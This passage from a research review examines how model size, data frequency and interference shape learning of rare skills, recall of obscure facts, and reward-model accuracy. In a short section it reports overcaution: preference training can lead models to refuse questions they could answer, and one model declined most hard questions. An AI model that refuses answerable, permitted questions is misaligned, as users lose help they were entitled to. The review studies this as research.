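where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from $b$ to $a$. A network that has learned the first $n$ skills then has the average loss

$$L_n = a + (b - a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The sum is the share of tokens that require a skill the network still lacks. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$, and the removable part of the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, the same form as the middle term of the fitted formula.

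Learning one more skill lowers the average loss by $(b - a)\,p_{n+1}$, which is less than any earlier skill lowered it. With $\alpha = 1$, the most common skill matters on 61% of tokens, the tenth on 0.6% and the hundredth on 0.006%. The hundredth skill takes as many parameters to learn as the first but lowers the average loss by a ten-thousandth as much.

In this theory, extra parameters help only with rare skills, because the network has already learned the common ones. A rare skill doesn't improve at all until the network is large enough to learn it completely. For Pythia, a family of openly published language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083. At that value, a skill 100 times rarer than another needs about 70 times as many parameters, and that increase lowers the removable part of the average loss by only 30%.

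Michaud and colleagues assume that a network must train on some minimum number of examples of a skill, so a skill that is 100 times rarer also needs 100 times as much text. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so learning the rarer skill by scale alone would take about 7,000 times as much computation. Adding examples until the skill was 100 times more common would have nearly the same effect on that skill without a larger network, provided somebody knew which skill needed them.

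Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to report whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of bits was odd or even. As the networks grew from 10 to 500 neurons, they solved more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved suddenly, while the average loss across all subtasks followed a smooth power law.

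The evidence from real language models is weaker. Most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several skills at once, but they concede that a smooth process may be a simpler explanation. They also grouped tokens that produced similar gradients in the smallest Pythia model, to roughly identify its skills. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The largest Pythia model didn't fit the power law, so they left it out when they measured its exponent.

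### Other explanations of the same curve

A power law in the average loss is not by itself evidence for a ranked list of skills. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to predict random walks on a graph with about 8,000 nodes. Neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law, yet the loss followed one in both model size and data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how loss falls with more data, using two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched models trained on two text collections, but it doesn't cover model size.

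The order in which a model learns skills may also depend on their structure as well as their frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews accounts in which skills build on one another, including a study of language models that learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A model might therefore learn a rare skill early if that skill is built from common ones. Skills that rely on several layers of hidden rules might be learned later, since *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data of this kind in which the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of layers.

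*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that if skill frequencies fall exactly in proportion to $1/k$, the quantization model predicts no benefit from a larger network, which contradicts what researchers observe. Measured token frequencies fall at close to that rate, so the model depends on skill frequencies falling slightly faster.

Liu and colleagues attribute a network's errors to superposition rather than to a lack of rare skills. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Their toy model is trained to compress many features of different frequency into a small number of dimensions, called its width, and then reconstruct them. Under weak superposition, it represents the most frequent features and leaves out the rest, which reproduces the skill-list theory. Under strong superposition, it represents every feature,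 and the error comes from the overlaps. The squared overlaps are roughly one divided by the width, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu and colleagues found that in four families of open language models, the size-dependent part of the loss fell with width at an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. However, they looked for overlaps only in the last layer and treated tokens as features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of this research, cautions that the match doesn't identify what causes the loss to fall throughout the network.

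Rare features are still at a disadvantage under strong superposition. In the toy model, the number of features with only small overlaps was about half the square of the width, or roughly 500,000 for a width of 1,000. These were mostly frequent features, and rarer ones overlapped more. On this account, a rare distinction is blurred in a small network and becomes clearer as the network widens. If so, a few human labels might be enough to strengthen a distinction that is already present, but they would have to do much more if the small network had never learned it.

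### Which features a network of limited width keeps

Huang and colleagues begin with the average loss too. They argue that a small model can't reach the loss of a sufficiently large one, even with unlimited data. As support, they cite a size exponent of 0.46 for models with unlimited data and 0.34 for models that divide a fixed budget of computation optimally between parameters and data. But the Chinchilla formula gives the same exponent in both cases. This follows from the derivation in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) once the loss is expressed in terms of $N$:

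$$L_{\text{optimal}}(N) - E = \Big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Big)\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}, \qquad L_{\text{unlimited data}}(N) - E = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

The argument still holds in a different form. With the values that Huang and colleagues quote, $\alpha = 0.46$ and $\beta = 0.51$, unlimited data would let a model match an optimally trained one at most about four times its size. The smaller model's remaining shortfall could be on common tasks, rare tasks or both.

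To find out what it is, Huang and colleagues analysed a network that learns a mixture of regression tasks, in which it has to predict numbers from other numbers. Each task depends on its own features of the input. All tasks share a hidden layer of $W$ units, which is the network's width. Let $p_t$ be the frequency of task $t$, and let $\lambda_{t,j}$ be the strength of its $j$-th feature, meaning how much the loss on the task falls once the network represents that feature. The feature's utility is

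$$u_{t,j} = p_t\,\lambda_{t,j}$$

Leaving out a feature adds exactly its utility to the average loss. The network has room for $W$ features, so it minimizes the loss by keeping the $W$ with the highest utility. Huang and colleagues prove that no mixture of features in the same units gives a lower loss.

In a hypothetical example with one common and one rare task, the $j$-th feature of each task has strength $\lambda_{t,j} = 1/j^2$. The common task makes up nearly all of the data, so its $j$-th feature has a utility of about $1/j^2$.

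| Frequency of the rare task | Width at which the network keeps its first feature | Width at which it keeps six features (91% of the task) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 65 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 195 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 605 |

At width 99, the network has removed 99.4% of the loss on the common task and none of the loss on the task with a frequency of 0.01%. Adding one more unit removes 61% of the loss on the rare task, which lowers the average loss by 0.0001. Using that unit for the common task's hundredth feature instead would have lowered the average by 0.00009999. The two options therefore reduce the average loss almost equally, but only the first reduces the loss on the rare task.

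In this example, a task that is 100 times rarer needs ten times the width. At a fixed depth, a transformer's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width, so if the rule carried over to transformers, the rarer task would need about 100 times as many parameters. Making the rarest task ten times more frequent reduces the required width from 100 to 32, which would cut the parameters to about a tenth. The common task loses almost nothing. These ratios depend on how quickly feature strengths fall, and nobody knows those strengths for real requests.

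Utility also depends on a task's complexity. A task that depends on many features of similar strength needs more width than an equally common simple task. When Huang and colleagues also varied complexity, some features of a rare task came before the weaker features of more common tasks, as the rule predicts.

In the experiments, networks learned features in nearly the predicted order. More training didn't make up for too little width. After a million steps, ten times the usual number, the loss on tasks that hadn't fitted into the network was still about the same as if it had always guessed the mean.

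### How common tasks erase rare ones

The utility rule describes where training ends up, but it doesn't explain how a network can learn a rare task at all when many updates from common tasks come between one rare example and the next. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single unit and two tasks. An angle $\theta$ describes what the unit represents. At 0° it serves only the common task, and at 90° only the rare one. With step size $\eta$, each common example reduces the angle by about $\eta\sin 2\theta$, and each rare example increases it by the same amount. Common examples are more numerous, so the unit drifts towards the common task.

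Suppose a rare example has just moved the unit slightly away from 0°. Each common example then takes back a share of about $2\eta$ of the angle, so the share left after $G$ of them is about

$$(1 - 2\eta)^G$$

With a step size of 0.01, about 82% of the change from a rare example is left after ten common examples, 13% after 100 and practically nothing after 1,000. If the next rare example comes that late, learning on the rare task starts from scratch. A second unit removes this interference because each unit can settle on a different task.

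The general result concerns the combined gradient of the common tasks, $G_F$. Its size has the limit

$$\|G_F\| \le 2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta}$$

where $\mu_1$ is the highest utility among the common features and $\delta$ is the part of the common tasks' loss that the network could still remove. A wider network can make $\delta$ smaller. Updates from common tasks then become weak, for the same reason that well-predicted comparisons have little influence on a reward model. But the rare feature also has to be worth keeping. If its utility is lower than that of every common feature the network holds, common updates will eventually replace it, and the network keeps learning and forgetting the rare task.

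Huang and colleagues tested retention by changing the spacing of rare examples without changing their overall frequency. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then inserted the missing examples in a single batch. Narrow networks improved briefly and lost the gain before the next batch, while wide ones kept enough of it to build on. So the difficulty of learning a rare task depends on how its examples are spaced as well as how frequent they are. A small network may learn a task from evenly spaced examples but fail when the same number come in widely separated bursts.

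### The test in language models

The researchers then trained language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, using the training code of OLMo, an open language-model project. They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, in about 50,000 batches, and inserted two artificial tasks into this text. For these tasks, they chose 100 tokens at random and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a token that indicates whether the first has the lower value. In the modular addition task, two of them are followed by the token whose value is the sum of their values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more.

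Each task has 10,000 possible examples. The researchers kept half for testing, so a model couldn't do well by memorising its training examples. They varied the frequency of examples in the training data from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. A frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ means one example in each batch of about four million tokens, and the lowest frequency means one in every ten batches.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models and did better on both training and test examples. On modular addition, only the larger models went from memorising the training examples to solving new ones, and only at the higher frequencies.

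Huang and colleagues found that the benefit of model size depended on how rare the task was. They compared models that had the same loss on ordinary text. At frequencies from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models of every size had about the same loss on the comparison task. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, less than a millionth of the training data, the smaller models levelled off one after another while the larger ones kept improving. With the same amount of computation, larger models also did better at this frequency. Scale can therefore help on rare inputs, and in this experiment size had its most distinctive effect there.

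Spacing mattered here too. The researchers inserted examples of the comparison task in groups of 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100, with correspondingly long gaps between groups to keep the total number of examples the same. Longer gaps led to a higher loss, though short gaps made almost no difference.

A direct test for interference used cosine similarity to compare the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would improve performance on the comparison task. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. It was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the billion-parameter model. When batches included task examples, the billion-parameter model's full gradient had a similarity of 0.08 ± 0.02 with the task direction.

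A positive similarity would by itself help the small model, but the similarity swung widely from batch to batch for reasons unrelated to the task, which indicates interference. In the measurements, which cover selected neurons in the first layer, less interference accompanied better learning, but this doesn't prove that it was the cause.

Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent in the data may be more efficient than enlarging the model, but they don't compare the resources each requires. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) offers some general support, although its target tasks were standard benchmarks, which aren't necessarily rare. Huang and colleagues also note that developers can often use later training to teach a small model what it failed to learn from the original mixture. A model that fails to learn a rare task therefore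 isn't necessarily too small to perform it.

The researchers acknowledge limits to their results. The experiment included no models above 4 billion parameters and none trained on far more text than usual for their size. The task frequencies were similar to those of tasks that language models learn from ordinary text, so rarer tasks may behave differently. In the language models, the researchers varied only task frequency, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They regard interference as one of several causes, since larger models can also represent more and learn more from each example.

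Even the rarest task in the experiment could appear about 5,000 times during training, whereas a random sample of comparisons for a reward model may contain only one or two that involve a rare behaviour. Better retention helps a network use examples spread thinly through its data, but it can't make up for comparisons that nobody collected.

### Larger classifiers and minority groups

Earlier work on classifiers had produced apparently conflicting results about how model size affects rare cases. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) studied data in which an easy cue, such as the background of a picture, usually agrees with the correct label. The minority groups are the examples where the cue is misleading. Even when these examples were given extra weight in training, larger networks made more errors on the worst-performing group than smaller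 ones did. Removing some of the majority examples worked much better than adding weight to the minority.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ordinary training instead, in which the developer doesn't know which examples belong to which group and weights them all equally. Across several kinds of image and text networks, larger models matched smaller ones on the worst-performing group and sometimes beat them. The gains were consistent for models pretrained on other data, so Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when the groups are unknown.

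The two studies trained their models differently, so both results can be right. A network large enough to fit every training picture may rely on the background for most of them and memorise the exceptions individually. Once it fits the exceptions, their remaining error is close to zero, so extra weight on them has little effect. Removing common examples makes the background a less useful cue. Neither study involved reward models, but together they suggest that increasing the weight of a few rare human comparisons may be a poor substitute for changing the mixture.

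### Why rare examples may have to be memorised

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a learner may need to memorise exceptions to get close to the best possible accuracy. In his informal definition, a learner has memorised an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably wouldn't have otherwise.

Suppose 1,000 rare kinds of case each make up 0.01% of the data, and each kind's label can be learned only from examples of that kind. Together they account for 10% of all cases. In a sample of 10,000 examples, about 37% of these kinds appear exactly once. A learner that ignores labels that appear only once can lose up to 3.7 percentage points of overall accuracy, even though each kind has little effect by itself. Hutter's lookup table is an extreme case because it relies entirely on memorisation.

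*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to cases a learner hasn't seen, proposing that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. The retention experiments by Huang and colleagues fit this view, because the larger models seemed to build a general rule from individual examples they had retained.

Wrong labels are the main difficulty. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, reports that a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable during training from a useful example of a rare kind. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and it is unclear how well the theory applies to typical datasets.

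Larger networks tend to memorise more, according to earlier studies that Huang and colleagues review, so extra parameters could preserve mistaken labels on rare comparisons along with useful ones. This is a serious concern for reward models because their labels are so noisy.

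## How recall of rare facts changes with scale

Much of the best evidence on scale and rarity concerns factual recall, for two reasons. Facts about obscure people and places are the clearest case of something a network has to memorise, since it cannot work out a village's founding date by reasoning. Researchers can also estimate how often a fact occurs in training text, which is much harder to do for a type of behaviour.

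### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal and colleagues made the founding measurement in a study first posted in 2022. They used software to identify the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of training text, then counted the documents that mention both a quiz question's subject and its answer. The count is rough. When they checked one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

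BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten documents supported the answer and over 55% when 10,000 did. People who could see the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions weren't simply harder.

To test whether the documents cause the recall, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents that supported a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many supporting documents. On questions with few, the first model had already done badly, so removing the documents changed little. The experiment is good evidence that documents cause recall of common facts, but the researchers didn't test whether adding documents about a rare fact would improve its recall.

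Kandpal and colleagues expected little from collecting more text. Making a dataset five times larger usually gave small gains, and mostly the same facts were well documented across five separately collected datasets.

On questions with fewer than 100 supporting documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, about six million times as many as the largest BLOOM has. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example instead, and the required size varied a lot between models and question sets.

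Such extrapolations are extremely sensitive to the slope. If accuracy rises by $b$ points for each tenfold increase in size, closing a gap of $g$ points requires a model $10^{g/b}$ times larger. For a hypothetical gap of 40 points, the model must be 4.6 million times larger if the slope is six points, and 100,000 times larger if it is eight. The models in the study are also old, as BLOOM dates from 2022 and the other families are no newer.

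### Rare facts as a measure of model size

Many companies don't disclose how many parameters their models have, so a more recent paper, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), estimates the number from how many obscure facts a model can recall. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers. Many are about when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on.

Six reference models of increasing size define the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six answered correctly. Li then tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and measured how much accuracy rose in each tier for a tenfold increase in size.

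| Tier | Reference model | Gain per tenfold increase in size, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

The overall score, which is the average of the seven tiers, rises by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. On the fitted line, a model with a billion parameters scores about 24% and one with a trillion about 72%. Extra size adds little on the easiest questions, which most models already answer, or in the two hardest tiers, where most open models are still too small. The strongest closed models do better on those two tiers. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the sixth, and the best scores on the seventh were between 22% and 28%.

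Some of this pattern follows from how the test was built. The tiers are based on which questions the reference models could answer, and Li dropped questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. But the tiers do track rarity to some extent. The median computer scientist had 6,859 citations in the third tier and 325 in the seventh.

The estimates for closed models are much less reliable than the general relationship. The paper's first version, in April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code replaced negative tier scores with zero, although the paper said it didn't. They also flagged 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. After correcting both problems, they got an estimate of about 1.5 trillion, which they didn't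 trust either. Li agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version estimates 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Newer open models recall no more of these facts than older ones of the same size, a finding that held up in all the checks by Sturb and LawrenceC. In the revised analysis of 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it rose by about two points a month. Better training methods have made small models much better at reasoning, but developers still seem to need more parameters to improve recall of obscure facts.

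Other 2026 results show accuracy improving while a gap between common and rare entities remains. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) had models write longer texts about both kinds of entity. GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level of popularity, while the smaller Llama and Qwen models were about twice as accurate on common entities as on rare ones.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, runs a test of about 6,000 factual questions from economically important fields. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest listed accuracy, at 57%. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the latest standings with 68%. The test doesn't sort questions by how often their answers occur in training text, so the results don't show how much of the rise comes from rare facts.

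### Reliable and slow at the same time

A gain can be predictable and still become very expensive, because each equal step in accuracy multiplies the model's size instead of adding to it. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, provide a formula that shows this for common and rare topics separately. They asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. Across 16 open models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit for the quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, was

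$$\text{quality} = \sigma\big(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19\big)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic in a public index, which stands in for its frequency in training data. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores. It gives the following values for the most and least documented topics in the study, with everything above 405 billion parameters an extrapolation:

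| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 10 billion | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 100 billion | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 1 trillion | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 10 trillion | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 100 trillion | 0.99 | 0.95 |

When models grow from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, recall rises by 0.20 for the common topic and only 0.04 for the rare one. From 1 trillion to 10 trillion, it rises by 0.09 for the common topic and 0.32 for the rare one. Whether scale helps more with common or rare facts therefore depends on how large the models already are.

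To find the size at which the rare topic reaches 0.90, note that $\sigma(z) = 0.90$ when $z = \ln 9 \approx 2.197$. The topic's frequency contributes $0.46 \times \log_{10} 32 \approx 0.692$, so

$$\log_{10} P = \frac{2.197 + 5.19 - 0.692}{1.48} \approx 4.52$$

which is about 33 trillion parameters. The same calculation for climate change gives 1.3 trillion, so the rare topic needs a model about 26 times larger. Smith and colleagues themselves report about 50 trillion for the rare topic and think the real figure is probably higher. The largest open model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, as the formula predicts, but only 0.43 on the rare topic, where the formula gives 0.56.

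Even 50 trillion is far below the 10¹⁸ that Kandpal and colleagues estimated. The tests are different, but the shape of the curve may explain part of the gap. In the table, a straight line through the rare topic's first two values would reach 0.90 only after about 25 tenfold increases in size, whereas the curve reaches it after four and a half. Straight-line extrapolation from small models can therefore greatly understate how much scale helps with rare facts.

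Larger models also recalled papers with fewer citations. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion.

In the formula, ten times as many works on a topic have the same effect as doubling the model's size. This doesn't show how much a developer would gain by repeating one chosen fact ten times. Additional works bring new facts to remember as well as repeating old ones, and Smith and colleagues didn't control what any model trained on. The models also chose which references to give, so the scores may reflect the best-known papers even on an obscure topic.

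### Proposed causes, measured and unmeasured

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, group the proposed causes by the stage at which they occur: initial training, the network's internal representations, later training on human preferences, and answer generation. The paper is a survey without new measurements, and the amount of evidence for each cause varies widely.

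The best-supported cause is that rare facts provide little training signal. In the retraining experiment, removing documents reduced recall. Huang and colleagues found signs that updates from common text interfere with rare tasks, although their tasks were artificial. Badhe and colleagues add that training can reward a common guess when the right answer is rare. Smith and colleagues' results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model fit this idea. Eight of the model's nine political science references were the same 1971 book with different publication years.

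The causes inside the network are less certain. Tokenizers, which cut text into the pieces a model processes, often split rare names into many fragments. Superposition may also harm rare features more than common ones, as it did in Liu and colleagues' toy model. Smith and colleagues based their formula on superposition, but they say other explanations could also fit the data.

Training on human preferences can make a model refuse questions it could answer. Badhe and colleagues attribute this partly to reward models trained mostly on common kinds of request. Refusal rates change between model generations, but it is hard to measure how much a model knows about the questions it refuses.

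The last proposed cause is that many systems discard unlikely tokens when generating text, and the right answer may be among them. This probably explains little, because a right answer with a probability of 1% would appear in only one sample out of 100 even if it were kept.

### Looking the fact up

In retrieval, a system searches for a fact and places the result in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have memorised it. Kandpal and colleagues first gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose dramatically, especially on rare facts, and the models did better on rare questions than on common ones, reversing the usual pattern. The researchers then added the top three passages from a simple keyword search to the prompt. The models still improved at every level of rarity, and again most on rare facts.

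The search worked slightly less well for rare facts, so retrieval doesn't remove the disadvantage entirely. Badhe and colleagues note that retrieval can also hurt on questions a model could have answered unaided, and that models have difficulty when retrieved passages conflict. But if someone has written a fact down, retrieval is probably much cheaper than using a model 26 times larger. It is less useful for rare behaviours, because there may be no document that describes the right response to an unusual request.

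### From facts to conduct

Each arbitrary fact a network stores takes up some of its capacity. Li calculates that specifying a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, and cites estimates that networks store two to four bits per parameter. One founding year therefore takes up the equivalent of two to five parameters, not counting the name of the place, and the founding years of a million places take up a million times as much. A rule such as "say so when you don't know the year" could apply to all million places without using more capacity for each one.

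Learning one fact about an entity also does little to help a model recall other facts about it. For the most prominent entities in Li's test, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened.

Models' responses to questions they can't answer have changed much faster than their recall. On the three hardest tiers, when GPT-4.1 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 98–99% of the time instead of declining to answer. For the small GPT-5 models, the figure was 3–4%. Training is unlikely to have covered each of these obscure questions, so the habit of declining must have generalised.

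Size doesn't determine this habit either. Artificial Analysis measured the same kind of rate and found the lowest value, 1%, in a model with a billion parameters. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, about 68%, and a net score of 46, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. So it answered about 22% of questions wrongly and declined only about 10%.

These comparisons are limited evidence that a small amount of human feedback can change a model's behaviour. A model can get very few answers wrong by refusing almost every question, even if it can't tell what it knows. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of questions in the fifth tier, while its predecessor refused 15% and scored far higher on the test overall. The companies' training methods also differ in many ways, and the results don't show how many human labels the change in behaviour took.

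Slow recall of facts therefore doesn't prove that rare conduct is slow to learn, but it matters directly when good conduct depends on a rare fact. A reward model comparing two answers that give different founding years can't reliably prefer the right one unless it recalls the year or looks it up. Some rules, such as a local law against something legal nearly everywhere else, resemble facts because a model can't derive them from its general habits.

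Even a simple rule can be hard to learn from rare examples. Huang and colleagues' smaller models, for instance, had difficulty learning modular addition. But more capacity doesn't always help. Badhe and colleagues cite work in which low-capacity models favoured rules over facts, while larger ones stored facts at the expense of applying rules to new cases. Tests of factual recall don't measure whether a model already represents the distinction that a rule depends on.

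## What larger reward models have been measured to gain

A reward model built from a larger language model recalls more facts, so it should notice more factual errors. It still has to learn people's preferences from comparisons, and extra parameters may help less with that. Developers can also try to improve a reward model by collecting more comparisons or letting it reason before it judges. Researchers have measured the gains from all three approaches, but mostly as averages over a benchmark's categories.

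### More parameters with the same comparisons

The effect of size is easiest to see in models that learned from the same comparisons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained seven reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the same 26 million comparisons. Four started from the Qwen3 family of language models and three from Llama, and all seven used the ordinary log-loss.

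The researchers tested the models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). In five of its six categories, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. RM-Bench varies the style of the answers, and in its hard condition the worse answer has the more attractive style.

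| Score, % | Qwen3, 0.6B | Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven benchmarks | 70.9 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 85.8 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 84.4 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 77.6 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 49.1 | 66.2 |
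| RM-Bench, easy | 90.3 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 97.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 54.8 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 70.1 | 86.5 |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models have higher average scores, but the gain per doubling in size shrinks from 2.9 points to 2.1 and then 1.5. Increasing the size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters removed 62% of the errors on safety and 52% on factuality, but only 19% on mathematics and 15% on precise instruction following, which tests whether an answer obeys specific instructions in the prompt.

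The last column shows that other properties of the underlying language model matter besides parameter count. Llama 3.1 and the largest Qwen3 model are the same size and were trained on the same comparisons, yet their averages differ by 6.5 points. That is more than the Qwen3 models gained from increasing the parameter count from 1.7 to 8 billion.

Liu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2%, against 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. They take this as evidence that good data can make up for size. But the two models are also built on different language models, and the larger one scored higher on both versions of RewardBench. Liu and colleagues trained nothing above 8 billion parameters because of the cost, and they accept that larger reward models would gain more.

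In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of sizes. They trained reward models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on the same public sets of comparisons. The table gives results for two of these sets, one with about 7,000 comparisons and one with about 800,000. The scores include a correction for length and formatting.

| Accuracy, % | 7B, 7,000 comparisons | 72B, 7,000 comparisons | 7B, 800,000 comparisons | 72B, 800,000 comparisons |
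|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of Chatbot Arena users | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 79.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 71.0 | 69.9 | 79.0 | 79.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 58.8 | 59.2 | 62.1 | 64.3 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 72.7 | 69.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 |

As the results on factual recall would suggest, a tenfold increase in parameters greatly improved scores on academic knowledge, by 6.6 points with the smaller set of comparisons and 11 points with the larger one. Extra parameters and extra comparisons therefore reinforced each other. In mathematics, the larger set added eight or nine points and the larger model added almost nothing. On predicting users' votes, the larger model added less than two points.

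The harmlessness scores were lower with larger models and with more data. This may reflect the particular test, because the 72-billion-parameter models scored one to two points higher than the smaller ones on RewardBench's safety section. The two sets of comparisons differ in source as well as size, so either could contribute to the differences between columns.

Comparisons between models from different developers are much less informative. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *RM-R1* that some small reward models beat larger ones from the same developer. On the average of three benchmarks, InternLM2's reward model scored 73.9% with 7 billion parameters and 73.6% with 20 billion. An earlier Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.5%, against 73.8% for one with 27 billion. But the two Skywork models started from different language models, and when Liu and colleagues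 tested updated versions of both on seven benchmarks, the order reversed, with the larger scoring 71.2% and the smaller 69.1%.

### More comparisons

Human labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues looked for preferences that people had already expressed. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over these pairs, and measured log-loss on 12 test sets as the amount of training data grew.

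In the three adversarial tests, the worse answer contains a planted error, misses the question or leaves something out. The loss on these tests fell as a power law in the amount of data at every model size, so more comparisons made even the smallest model better at spotting such flaws.

Six tests were objective, meaning their answers can be checked. With more training comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on all six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two, but its loss rose on harder tests, such as difficult science questions. The smallest model didn't improve on any.

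The remaining tests used subjective labels, which record the preferences of website users, trained annotators or GPT-4. On these tests, the loss soon stopped falling, or even rose, at every model size. Wang and colleagues suspect a mismatch over style, because length and formatting affected their models' scores less as training went on, while some of the labels favour long answers. When they corrected for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on the human labels, but more training data still brought no improvement, which they regard as an open question.

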